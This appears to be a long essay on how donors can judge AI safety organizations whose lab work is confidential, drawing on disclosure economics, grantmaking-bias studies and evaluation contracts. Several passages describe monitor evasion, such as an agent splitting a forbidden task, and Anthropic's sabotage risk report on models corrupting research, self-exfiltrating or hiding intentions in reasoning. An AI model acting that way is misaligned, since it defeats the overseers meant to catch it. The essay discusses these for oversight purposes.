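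Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the process with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the silent group, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing their grades. That lowers the silent group's average to 2.45, so students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst students are left, who have nothing to gain by revealing their grades.

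Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters.

If safety organizations could all prove their influence and publish the proof with no downside, the organization with the best evidence would publish it. The next best would follow to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, and so on, until a donor could safely assume that a silent organization had achieved very little.

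### An NDA as an excuse

This argument works only if the audience can tell when somebody is hiding something. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested that a more realistic model would drop this assumption.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In one of his models, as Smith presents it, some managers have no news and can't prove that they have none. When a manager is silent, investors can't tell whether he is uninformed or hiding bad news. Companies with uninformed managers are average on the whole, so they raise the price that investors will pay for any silent company, and managers with bad news can gain by staying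 silent. Bad news also stays hidden in several later models. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their common feature is that the sender can't prove a lack of evidence.

An NDA can work the way ignorance does in Dye's model. Tern has good news but can't reveal it, and a donor can't tell Tern from an organization that could speak freely and has nothing to report. Smith notes that the model also covers a manager who has information but can't credibly convey it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) give the comparison a firmer basis in *Random Disclosure Costs* by describing every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that the sender knows and the audience doesn't. Dye's model is then the special case in which the cost is randomly either zero or infinite. The penalty for breaking an NDA is finite but high enough to have much the same effect.

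Some invented numbers show who gains and who loses. Score each organization's influence from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly, and let a share *p* of organizations have NDAs that forbid them to reveal their scores. The rest can prove their scores for free. They will do so only if their score is higher than the rating donors give to silence, which is some number *T*. Smith's general condition for *T* then becomes:

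*p*(*T* − 50) + (1 − *p*)*T*²/200 = 0

If half the organizations have such NDAs, *T* is about 41, and donors who reason correctly give every silent organization that score. Those under NDAs actually average 50, so they lose nine points. Those that could have spoken but had little to show average about 21, so they gain about 20. If only 10% of organizations have NDAs, *T* falls to 24 and those under NDAs lose 26 points. A strict NDA therefore hurts an organization's reputation most when such agreements are rare, because donors are less likely to attribute its silence to one.

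### Where the analogy breaks

In Dye's model, whether a company has news is unrelated to how good it is. Whether an organization is under an NDA probably does depend on its influence, because labs sign NDAs with the organizations they let in, and those are likely to be more influential than average. A rating of 41 may therefore be too harsh for an organization that stays silent. Labs may also keep some of the largest successes secret because they fear embarrassment. Bertomeu and colleagues allow the cost of disclosure to depend on the facts being disclosed, but a donor would still have to guess how strongly the two are connected.

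Organizations also have some say in their contracts, whereas the managers in Dye's model don't choose to be uninformed. METR has sometimes negotiated the right to publish without a lab's approval. An organization that expects to achieve little has less reason to bargain for such a right, and might even welcome an agreement that explains its silence.

A donor often knows that an organization has something to tell. METR's tests of OpenAI's models were public knowledge, for instance, so donors could tell that METR had seen the models. For such cases Smith prefers an older kind of model, in which speaking carries a fixed penalty and only those with good enough news accept it. Suppose that an organization loses some goodwill, worth 20 points on the same scale, by asking a lab for permission to publish, and that the lab always agrees. Only organizations that score above 40 will ask. Silence then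 suggests a modest achievement, and Tern's excuse that it can't say is weaker than it sounds, although in practice labs sometimes refuse.

Finally, these models assume a very careful audience. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the basic theory in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as predicted, but without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence. Donors get very little feedback on confidential work, so they may penalize silence less than they should. That would benefit some honest organizations, along with others that have nothing to report.

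Research on employers gives some support to the broader prediction that NDAs make good and bad organizations harder to tell apart. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied Glassdoor reviews after California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to hide illegal conduct. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of employers that already had low ratings, and the gap between good and bad employers widened. Those NDAs had mainly concealed bad news, so they made bad employers look better. A safety organization's NDA can also conceal its successes, which is worse for good organizations.

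### Statements that cost nothing to make

Grossman's seller could prove the number of apples. A confidential claim is more like the boast in another of Grossman's examples, in which a doctor says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Patients can't easily verify this, mainly because it isn't detailed enough. "We improved safety practices at a leading lab" also lacks the detail that would make it easy to verify.

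Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such statements can still be informative, but become vague when the speaker and the listener want different things. The speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer.

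For example, suppose influence again runs evenly from 0 to 100, and every organization wants donors to rate it 10 points above the truth and minds missing that target equally in either direction. Donors can't take exact figures at face value, since everyone would add 10. But they can still rely on two rough statements. Organizations below 30 say "we had little influence", and the rest say "we had real influence". Donors who understand this give ratings of 15 and 65, the averages of the two groups. An organization at exactly 30 wants a rating of 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the statements. Those below 30 prefer the modest statement, and those above 30 prefer the bolder one. With three or more statements, some organizations would gain by choosing a higher one than they deserved. If organizations wanted 25 extra points, donors couldn't rely on even two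 statements.

Many organizations would presumably like the highest rating they can get, whether or not it is accurate. If they faced no penalty for a false claim, they would all make the bold statement and donors would learn nothing from it. In the two extreme cases described in the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who shares their interests and nothing useful to one whose interests are directly opposed.

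Safety organizations fall somewhere between these extremes. Many of their staff want money to go wherever it reduces risk the most, even if another organization gets it, and most people dislike lying. They also risk their reputations if a lie comes out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places provable statements and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum, and a confidential claim belongs near the cheap-talk end. The likelihood ratio of 2 in Tern's example depends on these restraints on lying. Secrecy reduces the risk to reputation, because the lab employees who could contradict a false claim are often not allowed to speak either.

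### What a true claim leaves out

Even if a donor were certain that a lab changed a decision because of Tern's work, the donor wouldn't know how big the change was. "We influenced a frontier lab" is true if Tern got a release delayed by three weeks, and also if it got an ambiguous definition fixed in an appendix. Labs accept small changes more readily than large ones, so a donor who isn't told the size of the change should expect it to be modest. Calling the change "big" helps only if the donor knows what the speaker considers small. The change may also have been temporary, as Gemini's improvement was after FAR.AI's warning.

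Tern's counterfactual influence could be much smaller than the change. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the lab's own engineers would have found the flaw before release. Then, even if Tern influenced the lab, there was only a 40% chance that it made a difference. For the donor who had reached 71% after hearing from an independent referee, the chance that Tern both influenced the lab and made a difference is about 29%. The referee can't easily give a better estimate than the 60%, since even the lab's engineers may not know what they would have found.

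The relationship that gave Tern its influence may also have done harm. Tern might have softened its public criticism to keep its access, and customers might have assumed, because Tern was involved, that it approved of parts of the system it never examined. The lab might have used Tern's test to make its agents more capable as well as safer.

An organization asking for money has little reason to mention these downsides and may not know about all of them. A referee asked to confirm the success may never have looked for them. For example, if a legislator dropped a proposal for mandatory audits because Tern was already testing the lab's models, Tern could have increased overall risk even though its claim about the monitor was true.

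## Does secrecy favor well-connected organizations?

Secrecy probably favors well-connected organizations. If a safety organization can't publish proof that it influenced a lab, it has to share the evidence in private conversations. For that to work, the organization usually has to know a funder who will listen, and the funder has to know somebody at the lab who can confirm the story.

Suppose Tern, the invented nonprofit that found a way past a lab's monitor, has a rival called Plover, which found an equally serious flaw at another lab. Both claim to have influenced the labs, but the details are confidential. Tern's director used to share an office with a foundation's grantmaker, and the grantmaker once worked with the engineer who rebuilt the monitor. Plover's founders came from bank security a year ago and know nobody at any foundation. Using the same invented numbers as before, the grantmaker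 talks to the engineer and raises the estimated chance that Tern had real influence to 71%, while the estimate for Plover stays at 33%. If the foundation funds only claims that are more likely true than false, it will fund Tern and reject Plover.

The grantmaker held Tern and Plover to the same standard. A call to an engineer at Plover's lab would have counted just as much, but the grantmaker knew nobody there. Small donors can't make either call. They can copy the foundation, which increases Tern's lead without anyone learning anything new, or they can ignore secret work.

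### The case against the insiders

Mowshowitz saw how much connections can matter in 2021, when he was one of six recommenders who helped SFF give away $9.6 million. He listed ten things that would get an applicant more money, whether or not they should. One was associating with insiders, though not so closely that a recommender would have to withdraw from the decision.

Insiders hear about funding rounds and know what recommenders look for. Recommenders who are short of time can rely on what they, or people they trust, already think of an applicant. Mowshowitz also noticed that recommenders gave the benefit of the doubt to groups with credible links to effective altruism, because such groups seemed unlikely to cause embarrassment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Most of the money went to organizations that openly identified with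 the movement, to which Mowshowitz does not belong.

Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. A vague worry about competence could badly hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz praised the other recommenders' honesty and blamed much of the problem on a lack of time. He also thought outsiders suffered from not knowing how the process worked, so he described it publicly in detail.

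SFF had more money that year than its recommenders could easily find uses for. Any one of them, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Outsiders therefore missed out more because they failed to reach a basic level of trust than because insiders narrowly beat them. An applicant with public results can reach that level by showing them to a stranger, but an organization with secret results can't.

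The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a nonprofit that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety measures, had trouble demonstrating its accomplishments even for work it could discuss publicly. When its institutional funding ran out in 2025, it asked the public for about $1.6 million to stay open. One reader replied that its accomplishments seemed hard to verify. The reader had searched the web and the effective altruism movement's main forum, and found that only two of CAIP's listed staff had ever posted on the forum.

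CAIP's director answered that nobody had raised this complaint before. CAIP sent a weekly newsletter to 1,400 subscribers and gave donors an annual report with a dozen examples of favorable press coverage. Anyone could attend its events and see which congressional staff came. The director would gladly have taken doubtful donors to meetings. Large donors eventually said other groups were more cost-effective, but couldn't or wouldn't say which results those groups achieved more cheaply.

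The reader, a potential supporter, looked for CAIP's evidence on a forum that insiders use, but CAIP had presented it in newsletters and at open events in Washington. CAIP could at least respond by inviting people to a meeting, which a group working under an NDA with a lab usually can't do. The exchange doesn't explain why CAIP lost its funding. The reader was not one of the funders who had turned it down, and had been giving only to animal charities when the two discussed CAIP's work in person. The reader also conceded that the criticism may have been too harsh, and disliked how secretive funders were about their reasons.

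The director later looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Judging by LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, none of them had made grants at a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. The closest had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job. The director argued that these teams judge most applications informally, without written scoring, and so may come to favor people and projects they feel comfortable with. The director had previously spent five years helping to run homelessness-services grant competitions that published their scoring rules and scores.

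CAIP's director had a stake in this argument. The census's findings also have an innocent explanation, since AI safety is a young field and few experienced grantmakers from elsewhere would know much about it. The census covers only where grantmakers have worked, and showing favoritism would require comparing the applicants they funded with the ones they rejected.

### What insiders may know

Relying on people you know can be a reasonable defense against being cheated. Oliver Habryka, who was a recommender alongside Mowshowitz in 2021, explained in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that rich donors rarely hire a stranger to give away their money, because a dishonest employee who took just 5% of a large fortune would get many millions of dollars. Donors instead choose someone they already have a strong relationship with. Habryka calls this a "trust bottleneck". A grantmaker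 who hears Tern's secret claim has a similar problem, because nobody can check it. If Tern's director has been honest about failures for ten years, that record is evidence for the claim. Plover's founders haven't had time to build such a record.

Familiarity can also hurt an organization. A grantmaker who shared an office with Tern's director may remember that the director always exaggerated. Plover's founders might exaggerate just as much, but the grantmaker wouldn't know.

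Formal criteria would remove some of the insiders' advantage, but they also miss things. Paying for measured results rewards whatever is easiest to see, as *donychristie's shortform* points out, and it works badly for unusual researchers and early science. donychristie also saw a large benefit in stating the desired results, because people can then argue with a foundation's goals instead of guessing at them.

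Formal scoring works particularly badly for confidential work. A rubric that awarded ten points for a documented change in a lab's policy would give both Tern and Plover zero. CAIP's director would let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why in writing. A grantmaker could then write that someone at the lab had confirmed Tern's story. Tern would regain its advantage, but the foundation would at least have a record of how much its decision depended on a personal contact.

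Well-connected organizations are not always secretive. METR has unusually good access to frontier labs, but it also publishes the terms of its work, so a donor doesn't need a contact at METR to learn that a lab has removed important evidence. However, METR's reputation probably helped it negotiate the right to disclose such removals. A newcomer such as Plover might have to sign whatever the lab's lawyers sent.

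### Telling information from favoritism

Both sides agree that connected applicants do better, but they disagree about why. Economists have found ways to test the two explanations in other fields.

Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, imagine a committee that promotes everyone whose grade is above zero. In simplified notation, a candidate who knows nobody on the committee gets

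grade = *r* + *v*

where *r* is the value of the candidate's record, which researchers can also see, and *v* is anything else the committee noticed. A candidate who knows a committee member gets

grade = *r* + *v* + *s* + *B*

Here *s* is the effect of what the committee learns about a candidate through the connection. It averages zero across candidates because some of this information is good and some is bad. Favoritism, *B*, is a bonus that raises every connected candidate's chances, whereas private information makes their results harder to predict from their records, since some with weak records succeed and some with strong ones fail.

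Even without favoritism, private information can help connected applicants as a group when a foundation's funding threshold is high, and can hurt them when it is low. Strangers such as Plover stay at 33%, so a foundation that requires at least 50% funds none of them, but it funds acquaintances whose claims check out. If it required only 25%, it would fund every stranger but reject some acquaintances, because a referee who checks a claim and declines to vouch for it lowers the chance from 33% to about 22%.

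The best evidence that expertise can outweigh bias comes from the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of working scientists score grant applications. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise weakly outweighed the harm from their bias.

Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists get cited more, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members had similar scientific qualifications to temporary ones but more influence. Applicants for these large grants had often nearly finished the research already, so to judge the quality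 of rejected proposals, Li matched their titles to papers the applicants published soon afterward and counted the citations.

Li's 2013 draft, which used almost 100,000 applications, estimated that one more related permanent reviewer improved an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as making the proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better. But the committees were also better at picking out strong proposals from related applicants. If they had treated those applicants like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2 to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3% for the published version.

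This result supports a grantmaker who judges Tern's work from an understanding of model testing. It provides less support for one who merely likes Tern's director, because citing somebody's papers is a professional connection that doesn't require friendship. NIH reviewers also had a detailed proposal, while a grantmaker assessing a confidential claim may have only a conversation.

Li's estimate also leaves out some long-term harms. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and their applications. Li also told the American Economic Association that a clubby field can discourage students from entering it. Plover's founders might respond to their rejection by refusing confidential work and testing only public models. They might equally return to bank security, in which case a comparison of grant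 applications would not include them.

### Close friends and acquaintances

Connections did more damage in Spain. From 2002 to 2006, candidates for Spanish professorships had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven people chosen by lottery. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) therefore compares candidates who could expect the same number of connections on their committee but got more or fewer in the draw. The paper's 2012 draft covers 967 exams and more than 31,000 applications, about 11% of which succeeded.

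| Candidate's tie to a committee member | Chance of promotion | Research by those promoted, compared with other successful candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or coauthor | 78% higher | Weaker before the exam and in the five years after |
| Colleague from the same university | 35% higher | Weaker before the exam and in the five years after |
| Acquaintance, such as a fellow examiner of a thesis | 19% higher | Stronger in the five years after |

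The committees seem to have used acquaintances as a source of information and done favors for close associates. The result for acquaintances is fairly uncertain overall but much clearer for junior posts, where a candidate's public record is a weaker guide to their future work. Committee members might also have known about good qualities in their close associates that publications don't capture, such as being helpful to colleagues, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubted that this could explain such a large advantage.

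Bramoullé and Huremović applied their own method to the same exams and reached a similar conclusion without using later publications. They found strong signs of private information in promotions to associate professor. In promotions to full professor, where candidates' abilities were presumably well known, they found strong favoritism but no signs of private information. In Italian academic promotions, they found favoritism at both levels and little or no private information. Among Chinese provincial leaders, favoritism accounted for the whole advantage of being connected to the party committee that decided promotions.

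The size of the Spanish effect is probably a poor guide to how large any similar effect is among AI safety funders, because the Spanish professors were unusually relaxed about conflicts of interest. Of the 832 professors whom the lottery assigned to judge their own doctoral students, only 22 stepped aside. SFF's recommenders declared their conflicts and voted on them before they began.

The finding about small disciplines may carry over better. Spanish candidates in those disciplines had more connections on their committees, and close connections helped them more. AI safety funding is a very small field, with only a few dozen professional grantmakers by Hazell's estimate. If its grantmakers behave at all like the Spanish committees, the most useful referee for Tern would be someone who knows its work but has no close relationship with its director, though such people may be hard to find.

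### When friends leave the room

The usual remedy for favoritism, asking conflicted evaluators to withdraw, may not be enough. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined how the Swedish Medical Research Council scored 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Reviewers weren't allowed to score applicants they were affiliated with, but those applicants still received 0.22 more points for scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, than equally productive applicants of the same sex without such ties. The remaining reviewers apparently favored their colleagues' associates.

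Wennerås and Wold expressed this bonus in terms of publications by giving each paper points equal to its journal's impact factor, which measures how often other scientists cite the journal. An applicant without ties needed 67 extra points to seem as competent as an applicant with ties, and the average applicant had only 40 points in total. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 29 to 105) because only about 14 applicants had ties to a reviewer. Some of them may also have been better scientists in ways the points didn't measure.

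The article became famous mainly for finding that women needed far more publications than men to get the same score. When other researchers repeated the analysis on later applications to Swedish medical research funders, women scored about 10% higher than men, but applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%.

Withdrawal had the opposite effect at SFF in 2021. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. The difference probably comes from how the two groups combined opinions. The Swedish council averaged its reviewers' scores, so the remaining reviewers could make up for the absence of an applicant's friend. At SFF, each recommender in effect spent a share of the money on their own favorites, so an applicant whose strongest supporter withdrew lost the money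 that person would have given.

Neither system has a rule for referees who don't take part in the decision. If Tern suggests that a foundation talk to a particular engineer, the engineer's opinion may decide the outcome, even though the engineer has no vote and nothing to withdraw from. Applicants for Swiss science funding can similarly nominate reviewers. *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications* reports that scores differed depending on who had nominated the reviewer, and that the difference changed little after adjustment for other factors. Like those applicants, Tern has good reason to suggest someone friendly.

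The council had refused to release its scores, and Wennerås and Wold got them only after a Swedish court ruled that the scores were public documents. They reported that reviewers did not resign in large numbers afterward, although people often defend secrecy by arguing that good reviewers would refuse to serve without it.

### Connections that don't help

A strict NDA can prevent a well-connected organization from using its connections to get credit for its work. Suppose Tern's director knows every major grantmaker, but the contract forbids even private hints about the work. A less scrupulous rival with fewer connections and no contract can tell those grantmakers a vague story about influencing a lab, and they may well believe it.

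Contacts inside the labs may also have become less useful since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. If lab employees now tell their friends less, the gap between Tern and Plover will narrow, but only because funders know less about Tern.

Outside critics don't need connections or a lab's permission to show what they recommended. A small group might publish a detailed critique of a lab's policy for monitoring its agents, and the lab might make the requested change six weeks later without mentioning the critique. Donors could at least see that the advice came first.

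But the critics can lose the credit to a better-connected organization. If Tern had privately recommended the same change, a funder who called the lab might hear about Tern's advice but not about the public embarrassment that made managers act on it. The managers may not even admit to themselves that the embarrassment mattered. Funders who rely on contacts at labs will therefore tend to overrate the organizations those contacts enjoy working with and underrate the ones that annoy them.

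Searches turn up no study that measures how much connections matter to AI safety funders, so the size of these effects is unknown. SFF might be a good place to measure them. In 2021 its largest funder, Jaan Tallinn, chose the recommenders partly at random, so researchers could compare applicants who knew a chosen recommender with applicants whose acquaintances weren't chosen, as in the Spanish study. They would need the names of the rejected applicants and of the people Tallinn might have chosen. With about six recommenders at a time, they would also need data from many rounds of grants. They could hardly measure the later success of confidential work, but Bramoullé and Huremović's method doesn't require that information.

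## Could contracts and laws make more of this work public?

Plover, the invented newcomer with no contacts at any foundation, would depend less on knowing people if it could publish a few basic facts about its work. The best time to ask for that right is before it signs an NDA, while it can still walk away. Some laws also require labs to disclose outside testing regardless of their contracts, but these laws cover much less than a donor would want.

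### Naming the relationship and ending the secrecy

At a minimum, an organization could ask for permission to say which lab it works with. This would answer the first of a donor's four questions, whether the organization did the work at all. METR already labels the evaluations on its website "Partnership" or "No company involvement". It labeled its GPT-4.5 evaluation "Partnership" in February 2025 and its DeepSeek-R1 evaluation "No company involvement" less than a week later. Labs sometimes volunteer the same information. In October 2026 Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators, and also mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face.

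A lab will probably object that naming an evaluator during a test reveals that a new model exists and tells attackers where to look. A clause could address this by letting the organization speak once the lab releases the model, or after six months if it never does.

An end date for confidentiality would help make the details public. One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Labs can fairly object that some facts stay sensitive much longer than others, and a lab that must choose one date for everything will choose a distant one, so Tern would do better to ask for several dates. It might name the lab at release and describe the flaw once the lab has fixed it, but never publish the monitor's design.

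### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

A redaction statement is most useful when the reviewer explains what kind of material is missing and which conclusions depend on it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an unusually detailed example. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had argued that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control. The report described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic released METR's review with the report.

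METR received a draft on August 20, 2025, and eventually saw much more than the public did:

- the report with nothing removed, alongside the version that Anthropic planned to publish
- a draft review by an internal Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety work
- unredacted samples from earlier tests of the models' behavior, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy
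- answers to a checklist about the model and its training, followed by written and spoken answers to further questions

METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could look for misrepresentations. Few outsiders get to make such a check. METR's was limited, because it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, but it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

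The public report left out technical details about how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic asked METR to judge these removals by four criteria.

| Criterion | METR's judgment |
|---|---|
| Scope | The removals were relatively small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred |
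| Justification | The details could help people misuse models or help competitors, as Anthropic said |
| Balance | Publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety, or even some harm |
| Materiality | Only the details comparing Opus 4 with the models before and after it affected METR's assessment |

The judgment on materiality helps a donor most. Anthropic's draft had hidden how the company ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this evidence. The final report therefore said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. The estimate stayed secret, and METR disclosed that it could not directly verify the figure. Readers still can't check METR's conclusion about the models' abilities, but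 they know it depends partly on this estimate.

METR's account of the process is better evidence of influence than the redaction statement. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A donor can therefore trace the correction to METR's question. Anthropic might have caught the error later without METR, but it had missed it when it first answered.

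METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, so it published the questions. By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had publicly discussed the training pressure in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of what METR learned in confidence became public within about ten weeks.

METR wrote the review under a mutual NDA that let Anthropic read the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review. A lab might be less willing to accept a statement that its redactions were unjustified, so the contract should let the reviewer write that statement and prevent the lab's lawyers from rewording it.

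### What a redaction statement can miss

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, used a similar format. But a statement about what a lab removed from a document doesn't necessarily cover evidence the lab never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic report that contained five passages the public couldn't see. METR did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

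The same problem affects reviews in which the lab removes nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but had made no redactions. The conclusions didn't change either. However, the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so readers can't use the lack of redactions to judge what evidence the report itself omitted.

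Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on October 20, 2026, five days after Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the new arrangement has no veto, but Jurkovic and colleagues did their entire review under the old terms.

A right to publish conclusions is valuable even when the lab removes most of the evidence. In November, METR could still report that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. From that range, readers who can't see the evidence can learn how confident METR was in its estimate.

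### Counting recommendations and briefing funders

A count of recommendations made and adopted would show whether a lab listened. METR and OpenAI both published such counts for gpt-oss. The review of Anthropic's sabotage report includes similar counts. An earlier version listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant, while the final version listed 12, three of them significant. The drop of 11 is not an exact count of fixes, because some of the 12 were new and Anthropic also dealt with some points that METR had raised only in conversation.

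Labs may object that a low adoption rate makes them look negligent even when the advice was bad. An evaluator could also raise its adoption rate by making many easy suggestions. The evaluator could address both problems by publishing how urgent each suggestion was and letting the lab explain its refusals, as OpenAI did for some of the gpt-oss recommendations.

Publishing both versions of the review, from before and after the lab's changes, is better still. METR (2026) did this in May for its review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research. It released the original review with an updated one that covered changes Anthropic planned to make, and explained the differences in an appendix. METR also promised to update the review again if Anthropic's published changes materially affected its opinion. OpenAI had refused to let METR publish a comparison with a draft of the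 gpt-oss paper, so a right to discuss drafts is worth negotiating in advance.

Permission to brief funders in confidence would help most with changes that a lab will never discuss publicly. No published agreement seems to include it. The closest precedent is from the 2025 sabotage review, when METR got permission to talk with Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Labs therefore seem willing, at least occasionally, to let two outside organizations discuss their work with each other.

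A foundation would be a harder case, because each extra person with access could leak information. Anthropic recently refused to share confidential material with a much more powerful body, a committee of the British House of Commons. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company in November about the evidence missing from METR's latest report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the material was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

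If Anthropic won't show this evidence to a parliamentary committee, it is unlikely to show it to a foundation. But a funder needs much less than the committee wanted. Tern's funder needs to know that the lab rebuilt its monitor because of Tern's test, but not how the new monitor works. A contract could allow Tern to tell up to two people at each foundation which recommendations the lab adopted, provided they sign their own NDA. Small donors would benefit only if the foundation then published its verdict. The clause would mostly help organizations that already have friends at foundations, unless Tern could brief any serious funder who asked.

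### Announcing a withdrawal

The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without the public being told. A safety organization could instead publish the list of participants at the start, or reserve the right to announce any withdrawal.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. When a US public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce the change within four business days on Form 8-K. It must also disclose certain disagreements with the auditor and ask for a public letter saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's account.

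Unlike public companies, which must be audited, labs can refuse a voluntary assessment. A lab may never join if it expects to look guilty for withdrawing, even for a harmless reason such as a staff shortage. As a compromise, an organization could report that six companies started and four finished, without naming the two that left. Readers might guess which two, since there are so few frontier labs, but they would at least know that the report doesn't cover every company that took part.

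### Standards that evaluators could share

One small organization has little chance of winning all these terms if the lab can find another that asks for fewer. Evaluators could bargain better if they agreed on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent research organizations, has proposed some in a standard called AEF-1, which covers access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations.

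The rules are less settled for evaluators who work inside a lab. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so a shared standard should cover funding as well as publication. METR's policy of disclosing any conflict of interest that it can't mitigate would be a reasonable start.

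Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the results. This suits confidential work because a verdict can be informative even when the evidence is secret. Suppose Tern's lab had claimed that its monitor would catch an agent that splits a forbidden task into small pieces. Tern could have published that the claim was false, and later that it had become true, without explaining how to beat the monitor.

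METR's July 2026 proposal on investigating AI incidents covers what to ask and how to share the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation worked roughly this way. Wijk and colleagues published within a month and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

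METR has since published standing offers to developers in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, including proposals to study a lab's internal incidents, its control over its agents and the effect of AI on its research. Each proposal is also meant to help the developer share the resulting evidence with the public. Donors can compare what METR asked for with what a lab eventually allowed, which they can't do when the whole negotiation is private.

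### What the laws reveal

Frontier labs that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets each company set the terms. Laws go further in some respects, although much of the resulting information goes to officials rather than the public.

| Rule | What reaches the public | What goes to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
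| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of serious incidents, and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model reports, with outside evaluators' reports where available |

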